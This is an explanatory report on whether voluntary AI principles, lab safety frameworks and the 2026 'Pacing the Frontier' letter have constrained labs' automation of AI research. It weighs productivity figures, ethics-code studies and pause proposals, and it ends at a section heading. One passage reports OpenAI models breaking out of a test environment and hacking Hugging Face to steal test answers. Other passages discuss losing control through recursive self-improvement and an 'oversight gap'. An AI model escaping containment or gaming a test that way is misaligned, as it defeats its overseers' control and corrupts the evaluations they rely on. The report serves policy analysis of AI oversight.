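# Have voluntary AI principles constrained how labs pursue self-improvement?

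## What self-improvement means in AI labs, and how to tell whether a promise constrains it

Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and engineering, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. It could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". By 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models every day to build the next ones, and many had made public promises about how they would handle the danger. These are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required them when the companies made them. It is harder to tell whether the promises changed what the companies did than whether the companies kept them.

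*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers, officials and company staff, divides AI R&D between two jobs. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running. Research scientists form hypotheses, decide which experiments deserve computing power and interpret odd results. AI took over much of the engineering before it made headway on the science. Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some companies include any contribution a model makes to its successor. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that self-improvement in this loose sense had been going on for years. Others reserve the term for a process that runs without people, which no company had announced by September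 2026.

### Code, productivity and pace

People discussing automated research often confuse the share of code that AI writes, the productivity of researchers, and the pace at which model capabilities improve. A large change in one can accompany a modest change in another.

The best-known figures come from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude and published the essay. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

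Even the share of code that AI writes depends on what one counts. Anthropic's leaders had earlier put it at 90%. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputed this, estimating that AI then wrote about half of the merged code. The figure came closer to 90% only if one also counted single-use scripts.

Producing eight times as much code also doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, and Favaro and Clark call the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. They also cite a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though they expected the true number to be somewhat lower. People with AI tools also take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked 349 technical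 workers about the value they created as well as their speed.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself (some colleagues disagreed), tried to work out productivity from the code figure. He used a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research output is

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, other work stays the same and code rises eightfold, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The answer barely moves if one assumes that code can easily replace other work, or that it hardly can. It moves more if the code itself has changed. AI may write longer code for the same function, and engineers may ask for tools that they would never have bothered to write by hand. With a rough correction for length, Kwa's estimate fell to around 2. His central figure was 2.5.

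The pace of progress rises even less, because research needs computing power as well as people. Kwa borrowed a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research varies with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays fixed, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make research about 1.8 times as fast. So the same lab can truthfully report that it produces eight times as much code while progressing less than twice as fast.

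Estimates differ on how much productivity must increase to double the pace. Kwa's figures imply about 3.5 times. Redwood Research guessed about 5 times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and took Anthropic's own statements to imply something near 40. Given the same evidence, a company that believes the figure is near 40 will think it is far from danger, while an outsider who believes it is about 3.5 will be alarmed.

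Faster progress also doesn't prove that research done by AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models are a new kind of product that human researchers could have invented without AI's help.

In mid-2026, AI was still poor at choosing the next step in research. Favaro and Clark described a test on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's next step to the human's 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* went beyond code and estimated how much of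 the company's R&D work AI performed. Claude led 26% of it in August, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. Claude models also did the grading, so the exact share is less certain than the increase.

Critics doubted that this amounted to much. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that more AI-written code showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote of a "hype train". Giansiracusa's point about the code figures is fair, since they are weak evidence of pace. But it looks weaker after November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP,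 2026).

### Why labs want automated research, and why critics fear it

Labs want to automate AI research mostly for speed. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, at all hours. Competition also matters. Toner and colleagues expected it to push companies to automate as fast as they could, even if the companies disliked the effects. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, ABC News reported. In May, Clark had put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Executives speak of advances in science and medicine, and automation can also help with safety. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied how a weak model might supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between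 the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Critics fear that people will understand less of the research and have less time to react to its results. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told the ABC News reporters that automating AI research was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap" between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can check one another, or widen it, because agents produce more code and decisions than the remaining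 staff can review. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that small flaws in a model's behaviour could also grow as each model builds the next, "until we lose control of them". Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so much of this could happen before outsiders notice.

Favaro and Clark argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work on the most capable models, and said that Anthropic would help build the means of checking that everyone had stopped. The closest they came to a promise was saying that, if such means existed, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" provided that other leading developers verifiably did so too. This is a competitor clause, a provision that makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. They acknowledged that several labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and that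 training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Somebody would also have to decide what starts and ends a pause, which they left open.

Giansiracusa did not think the call was genuine, and Scientific American noted that it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, objected that enforcing a pause is harder than detecting a cheat, because no government could enforce one on another large state. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, supported the warning but observed that the essay never mentions China. Whatever the motives behind it, the promise requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals act and someone can verify that they have.

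### Three kinds of promise

Researchers who sign a set of principles speak for themselves, and their employers may go on as before. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites an example, a call by scientists from several countries for a "red line" against AI systems that improve themselves without explicit human approval. The wording is strong, but the signatories did not have to show that any particular lab complied.

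Companies sign pledges, often to a government and alongside their competitors. A pledge commits the organisation, and breaking one can be embarrassing. But the wording tends to be general because many firms have to agree on it.

A safety framework is a company's own written policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It can be far more detailed than a pledge, specifying which test scores matter and which staff must sign off. The company can also change it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies have largely set the risk thresholds themselves.

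Most frameworks follow an if-then design. If a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold, the company must have a required safeguard in place before it continues. The threshold can be a level of ability or a rate of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an industry-wide version that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026. Labs would adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

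The design works best for abilities that are easy to test, and automated research is hard to test. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that many of the available measures lag behind the automation, and that nobody has said which value would be too high. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. For example, Anthropic once worded its threshold roughly as the point when AI doubles the pace of research. A threshold like this does not count growth in computing power. Kwa calculated that if computing power grew eightfold in two years, research could be moving about five times as fast by the time the threshold applied.

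### Five questions for every case

A promise constrains a lab if the lab acts differently because of it. A lab can fully keep a promise without being constrained by it if it promised only what it already planned to do. Five questions help to tell whether a promise constrains a lab.

1. Does the text require anything specific about automated research? A promise to "develop AI responsibly" is compatible with almost any conduct.
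2. Did its triggering condition occur? Until it does, the safeguard remains untried. The answer can be contested: METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold which the company thought it had not reached.
3. Did conduct visibly change? A delayed training run counts, as does a model that the company withholds from its own researchers. A new policy document does not. Outsiders may see only part of the picture, since companies keep much of the evidence secret.
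4. Would it have changed anyway? Companies also delay models because the models are faulty, because chips are scarce or because a law demands it.
5. Did the text survive once it became costly? A company that drops a requirement just as it begins to hurt has shown how little the requirement could hold back.

Suppose an imaginary company, Tarn, publishes a safety framework. In it, Tarn promises that if one of its models can complete half of a fixed set of research tasks without help, it will keep that model off its main computing cluster until outside reviewers have tested the monitoring system. The promise is specific because it includes a measure, a level and an action.

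In March a new model completes 47% of the tasks. Engineers then give it better software tools, and it completes 55%. The framework does not specify which tools to allow, so Tarn could argue that the model has not yet reached the threshold. Its safety team instead accepts the higher score, so the condition is met.

Tarn had planned to put the model on the cluster on April 1, but it waits until the reviewers finish on May 20. The reviewers publish both dates, so the seven-week delay is visible. The cluster was due to be closed until April 22 to install new chips, so the model would have waited three of those weeks anyway, and the framework accounts for the other four.

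The promise held Tarn back for four weeks in the spring. In July a competitor releases a stronger model. Tarn raises its threshold for a review from 50% of the tasks to 80%, and adds that it may proceed without a review if a rival has already done so. Its next model completes 70% of the tasks, so Tarn puts it on the cluster without a review, as the new text allows.

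## Do written ethics codes change what engineers decide? The controlled studies

In the Tarn example, the safety team accepted a test score that it could have disputed, and the framework took effect only because of that choice. Every written commitment depends on people making choices like this one. Researchers have studied for decades whether written rules influence such choices, mostly in ordinary businesses and with codes of ethics unrelated to AI.

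### The ACM experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, adopted a code of ethics for software development in 1972. It intends the code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does. The study recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years of experience.

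Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text.

All participants then read 11 short scenarios. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. Four came from an earlier study of business students. The researchers favoured scenarios that had divided opinion in a pilot, because a code can't help much where everyone already agrees. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers then compared the answers of people who had seen the code with those of people who hadn't.

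The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 scenarios between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not, among either students or professionals. They also tracked whether students looked at the code, and excluding the two who had barely looked at it did not change the result. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected inspections and cut pollution while they lasted. In that scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

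Other writers soon cited the experiment as proof that codes don't work. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) took it to show that the effectiveness of codes "is almost zero". *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) said that the code has little effect on developers' day-to-day decisions. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the experimenters, was more careful, telling his university's news service that the team was "unable to find any effect" (NC State, 2018).

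His wording is right, because the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Suppose half of the professionals would choose a given action without the code. With groups of 49 and 56, the code would have to shift that share by about 27 percentage points for a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting its influence. For the students, the shift would have to be about 35 points. In the scenario on user data, 28% of the students who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 44% of those who had not. Among professionals, the figures were 31% and 39%. A small real effect could produce this pattern, but so could chance, since there were 11 scenarios to pick from.

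The treatment was also weak. Participants read a code once, for a fictional company, with no boss, deadline or penalty. They reported what they would do, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act as they say they will. The result makes it unlikely that handing developers a list of principles changes their stated choices much, but it doesn't show what a code does after years of training and enforcement.

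In a more encouraging incidental finding, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggested that well-known cases might influence developers more than general principles do. But they had not randomised who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

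### Seventy-nine studies of business codes

The wider research on business codes is just as hard to interpret. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether company codes work. It reported that 35% of the studies found codes effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

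This tally doesn't measure how well codes work, since it gives a survey of one firm the same weight as a study of hundreds. Kaptein and Schwartz were more interested in why the studies disagreed. Some researchers defined a code as a statement of values, others as a set of specific rules. Some asked whether codes reduced fraud, others whether they improved a company's reputation. Most checked only whether a company had a code, not what it contained. One study looked for an effect on diversity without checking whether the codes mentioned diversity.

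The results also depended on the method. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their perceptions, and these questionnaires tended to produce flattering results. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Studies of students had less favorable results. Kaptein and Schwartz thought this might be because many of these studies tested decisions made immediately after reading a code, which they called "a rather simplistic approach". The ACM experiment used much the same approach ten years later.

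An older experiment in the review also helps to explain the ACM result. In 1979, Hegarty and Sims had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks. Students who had read a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour made more ethical decisions than those who had read a letter that didn't mention ethics. In the ACM experiment, even the people who didn't see the code had heard that their company cared about ethics. That experiment therefore tested whether the ACM's text adds anything to a general appeal, which is a harder test than comparing a code with no mention of ethics.

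Only four of the studies used more or less objective records of conduct. One looked at 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because a company in legal trouble has more reason to write a code. In another study, damage to company vehicles at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. This is one of the few before-and-after measurements, but it covers a single organisation, and one of the researchers was Kaptein, who has helped more than 40 companies develop their codes.

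In another experiment, from 1982, participants imagined that their boss had made a large error in a report and wanted them to sign his version and destroy the correct figures. The researchers told one group that the company's code protected employees who reported the truth to the boss's superior. They told the other group that the code didn't cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. The researchers concluded that codes aren't very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz objected that the experiment showed only that the manager had more influence than the code. Their reading gives little more reason to expect that a document will hold back an ambitious company.

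### The case against principles without enforcement

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of the institutions around them, which AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest, while AI companies and their staff owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long tradition of defining what makes a good doctor, which the profession has revised after its worst failures, and hospital ethics committees apply the principles to particular cases.

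Medicine also has penalties. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas the ACM can at most expel a member, who can go on writing software.

Mittelstadt also objected to the wording, because people who disagree about what fairness requires can all sign a principle that AI should be fair. Their disagreement comes out only when somebody has to act on the principle. A company gives up nothing by signing and may improve its reputation at once.

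Hagendorff reached a similar conclusion after comparing 21 sets of guidelines, including the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter. He argued that companies reward speed, while engineers lack the training and standing to raise ethical concerns. He cited the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". He added that talk of an AI race makes precautions look like handicaps, and that guidelines can do harm if they persuade legislators that the industry can govern itself.

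Hagendorff acknowledged exceptions. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI project, after its employees protested. He thought the company's fear for its reputation might explain the decision as well as principle does.

Both writers argue mainly from incentives, so their case doesn't depend on the ACM experiment. If they are right, companies will set their principles aside when those principles conflict with a product launch, which researchers can test inside companies.

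### What ethics staff describe

Interviews with the staff who apply the principles largely support this. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. It describes a "decoupling" between the companies' public policies and their daily practice. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff had little authority and relied on persuasion. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president was willing to back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. A researcher who had worked at several companies avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product.

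Companies judged teams by metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to produce metrics for their own work. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring bias, engineers asked what score they had to reach, "80%? 85%?", and often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. An intern on one team had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee left his company because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing that would protect him.

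Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed to take part may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to speak. As a small check from the product side, the researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about their companies' ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

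Companies have become more organised since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, testing for bias often depended on individual volunteers. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated staff, set procedures and internal audits. Some employees' performance targets now include documenting AI models. In 2023, one researcher returned to the 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

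Priorities changed less, and more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies put this work behind the rest of AI development. Staff said they had time only for superficial checks, and some feared the procedures were turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, also found that 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature is therefore much better evidence of staff experience than of whether guidelines changed the systems companies built.

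It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from voluntary principles. Practitioners in several studies won support by citing laws, including some not yet in effect. If managers paid for bias testing because they expected the European Union's AI Act, they might have done so without any published principles.

### Codes as part of an organisation

Defenders of codes have a good reply to the null results. They argue that reading a code isn't enough, and that it works when a company trains people to use it, gives them somewhere to report problems and punishes those who ignore it. The one study in the 2008 review that found harm supports them. The Ethics Resource Center reported in 1994 that a code alone worsened employees' views of ethical behaviour at work, but the effect was positive when the company added ethics training and an ethics office. In another reviewed study, students worked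 through a manager's in-tray, and the code influenced their decisions only if it carried sanctions.

Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, put several of these factors into one statistical model. The existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour he studied. The model explained 32% once he added the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of the organisation. This doesn't prove that embedding a code improves conduct, since managers who take a code seriously may run a better company in other ways.

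Mittelstadt accepts much of this. In a meta-analysis he cites, which pooled the results of earlier studies, codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. He disagrees with the defenders mainly about whether AI companies are likely to do so.

By 2023, some of the people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that already required an impact assessment at the start of each product's development. If the assessment classed the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. The staff who described this process mostly liked it and thought it would catch problems that might otherwise be missed. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes a related process, in which internal auditors check a system against broad principles before release. Such an audit would make a vague principle more useful, but it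 could constrain a company only if somebody had the power to act on the findings.

### From an engineer's choice to a company's decision

Some decisions about automated research resemble those in the experiments, such as whether an engineer reads an AI agent's code before merging it or reports an agent that behaves strangely. The research on individuals is a fair guide to these choices, and it suggests that a required review will influence them more than a page of principles will.

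Developers now write rules for the agents as well. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 files that tell coding agents how to work on software projects. They found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files, often rules requiring the agent to get human approval before it acts. Many of these statements may be ordinary good engineering, and it isn't yet known whether agents obey them. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers could also enforce limits through permission settings. Such settings could prevent an agent from starting a training run, however it interprets its instructions.

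Executives make a different kind of decision when they choose how much research to hand over to AI and whether to slow down, and the experiments provide little evidence about it. The organisational studies are more relevant. They suggest that codes work best when senior managers support them, which is not reassuring because senior managers in the leading labs want research automated. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews, found that lab researchers regularly discussed recursive self-improvement with colleagues and that their superiors encouraged it. Staff in that position would have to follow the code against the wishes of the people who enforce it.

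Safety frameworks improve on the older principles by being more specific. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both set capability thresholds for AI research. An engineer who asks what score matters can therefore get at least a partial answer, which weakens the objection about vague wording. The objection about penalties still applies, because a company can discipline an employee who breaks its code, but only a government, customer or investor can penalize the company for breaking its own promise.

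## The 2017 Asilomar principle on self-improvement and what its signatories did next

In January 2017, the heads of several AI labs met academics at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The meeting produced 23 principles for AI, including one on recursive self-improvement. Nobody can penalise a signatory for ignoring that principle, so it could only matter if the people who endorsed it acted on it while running their labs.

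### What the principle asks for

Under Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Because the principle includes quantity, it also covers a system that makes many copies of itself without getting smarter. The wording is unusually firm, since only three of the 23 principles use "must" and most of the others use "should".

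The principle calls for control measures but doesn't ban self-improvement or call for it to slow down. It doesn't define "strict" or "rapidly", or specify who should apply the measures. Suppose engineers at one lab read every change that an AI agent makes to the training code, while another lab has a second AI model check one change in a hundred. Both labs could call their measures strict, and the text gives no basis for disputing either claim.

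The word "designed" leaves another gap. Much of the automation since 2017 has come from coding assistants, which companies sell to programmers and use to build their next models. A lab could argue that the principle doesn't cover such a tool because nobody designed it to improve itself. That argument would be harder to make about a fully automated AI researcher, which OpenAI is trying to build.

Principles 5 and 16 are also relevant. Under Principle 5, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under Principle 16, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. A company that deliberately hands its research over to AI has made that choice, so it complies with Principle 16.

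### How the principles won support

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a list and surveyed the attendees before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups revised the list, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of a principle. The organisers then polled all the attendees on each version. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

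Such a high bar favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel, at a workshop just before the conference, on whether self-improvement would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". People with any of these views could agree that a dangerous system needs strict control, but they would have found it much harder to agree on a test score at which the controls should begin.

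Some signatories had doubts even about the general wording. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist, signed although he thought that worrying about superhuman AI distracted from job losses and terrorism. Patrick Lin, who attended the conference and directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, said in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* that it was harder to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity".

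Several signatories led AI labs then or later. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Google's Jeff Dean, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and went on to found xAI in 2023. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, also endorsed the principles. Another signatory, Anca Dragan, was then an assistant professor at Berkeley and now leads AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

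Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, attended the conference, but neither is among the signatories that the institute named in 2018.

The institute also said that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. This is weaker than saying the companies had adopted them. Anyone can sign on the institute's website, which shows 5,720 signatures.

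### What followed

The clearest official support for the principles came from the California legislature, which endorsed them in August 2018 with no votes against. The institute called the endorsement historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

In 2023, a member of the state Assembly proposed an almost identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for lawmakers, notes that the principles are not legally binding and lists no registered support or opposition from any company or group. By contrast, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. The companies had little reason to oppose a resolution that imposed no requirements on them. The Assembly passed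 the resolution 74 to 0, and the last step listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) is its referral to a Senate committee nine days later.

The principles assign nobody to check whether signatories follow them, and they require no reports. In February 2017, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the public would have to trust technology elites to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities. He found the two principles on transparency far too narrow, since one applies after an AI system has caused harm and the other applies to the use of AI in judicial decisions. Neither would require a lab to disclose that it was automating its research.

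Some of the signatories' labs later worked openly on automating AI research. OpenAI, under Altman, set a target date for its automated researcher. In May 2025, Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The saving was small, but an AI system had helped improve the process used to train its successors.

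Neither announcement violated principle 22, because the principle allows self-improvement under control. Both companies also test and monitor their models, which they could describe as strict safety measures. But they have other reasons to do this, such as protecting their systems from attack and avoiding faulty products, and neither has made a visible decision because of the principle. The wording has not changed since 2017, and no signatory has had to give anything up to comply with it.

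### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

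The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* on the day it appeared. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies. Almost a quarter withheld their names. At least eight signatories had attended the Asilomar conference, including Amodei, Clark and Dragan. By early August the number of signatories had passed 1,300.

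Employees signed the statement as individuals, with their job titles beside their names, and those who added comments did so "in a personal capacity". But OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development.

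The statement contains no promise to slow down. Even if Washington agreed to the full request, the labs could continue at full speed while others developed the tools, and the text doesn't commit the labs to using them afterwards. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

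### Why the signatories turned to government

The statement's main argument is that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each lab might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind, and one that keeps going while the others slow down gets ahead, so each has a reason to race whatever the others do.

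A government could change those incentives by holding every company to the same rules and checking that they comply. It could also negotiate with China, which no American company can do with much authority. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to slow their work might break antitrust law, although the statement doesn't mention this.

The timing also had a more immediate cause. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reported that the incident appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

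Competition is a good reason for a lab not to stop on its own, but a weaker reason to promise nothing, because a lab can make its promise conditional on what its competitors do. For example, it could agree to stop a certain kind of training run if three named competitors do the same and an outside auditor confirms it. If the competitors refuse, the lab loses nothing by offering. Auditors still lack a reliable way to check, but the labs could start work on one without waiting for the US government.

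John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, made a similar point in his comment on the statement. He wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, "even before the USG gets involved". Other signatories were less sure that the mechanisms would help. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the mechanisms should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

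Politicians who welcomed the warning wanted to go further than the statement. In August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer announced his support and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead called on all frontier labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The Asilomar signatories had endorsed much the same kind of cooperation in Principle 5 nine years earlier.

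### Did the statements set an agenda?

Defenders can say that such statements were never meant to bind anyone. A statement can make a worry respectable and show people at rival companies that they share it, so that more detailed commitments can follow. On this view, the Asilomar principle succeeded, because by the end of 2024 the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treated AI's ability to do AI research as a danger requiring safeguards.

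A direct influence is doubtful because Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, more than six years after the conference. OpenAI published its charter much sooner, in April 2018, and addressed the worry about racing by promising to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to building highly capable AI. But the charter doesn't mention self-improvement.

The frameworks also rely on capability thresholds, which are absent from the Asilomar principles. Anthropic modelled its levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The worry about self-improvement goes back at least to Good's 1965 essay, and some of the people who later ran the labs were already discussing it when they arrived at Asilomar. They might well have written similar frameworks without principle 22. The conference may have helped by bringing them together, but that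 kind of influence is very hard to trace.

The case that the 2026 statement had an effect is stronger, because people who signed it made more specific proposals within months. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits for the labs in November, and in December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published a paper on how to measure capabilities for "pacing the frontier". But the statement may have reflected a change of mood more than it caused one, since Anthropic had already called for the means to slow down in June. Pachocki's plan goes further than the statement he signed, because the labs would adopt the limits themselves, as the state lawmakers had urged in September.

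## Company pledges to governments, and how well they were kept

The labs had been making joint promises to governments for more than three years when Pachocki proposed common limits for them. These pledges commit whole companies, so outsiders can compare each promise with what the company did afterwards, if it discloses enough.

### The White House commitments of 2023

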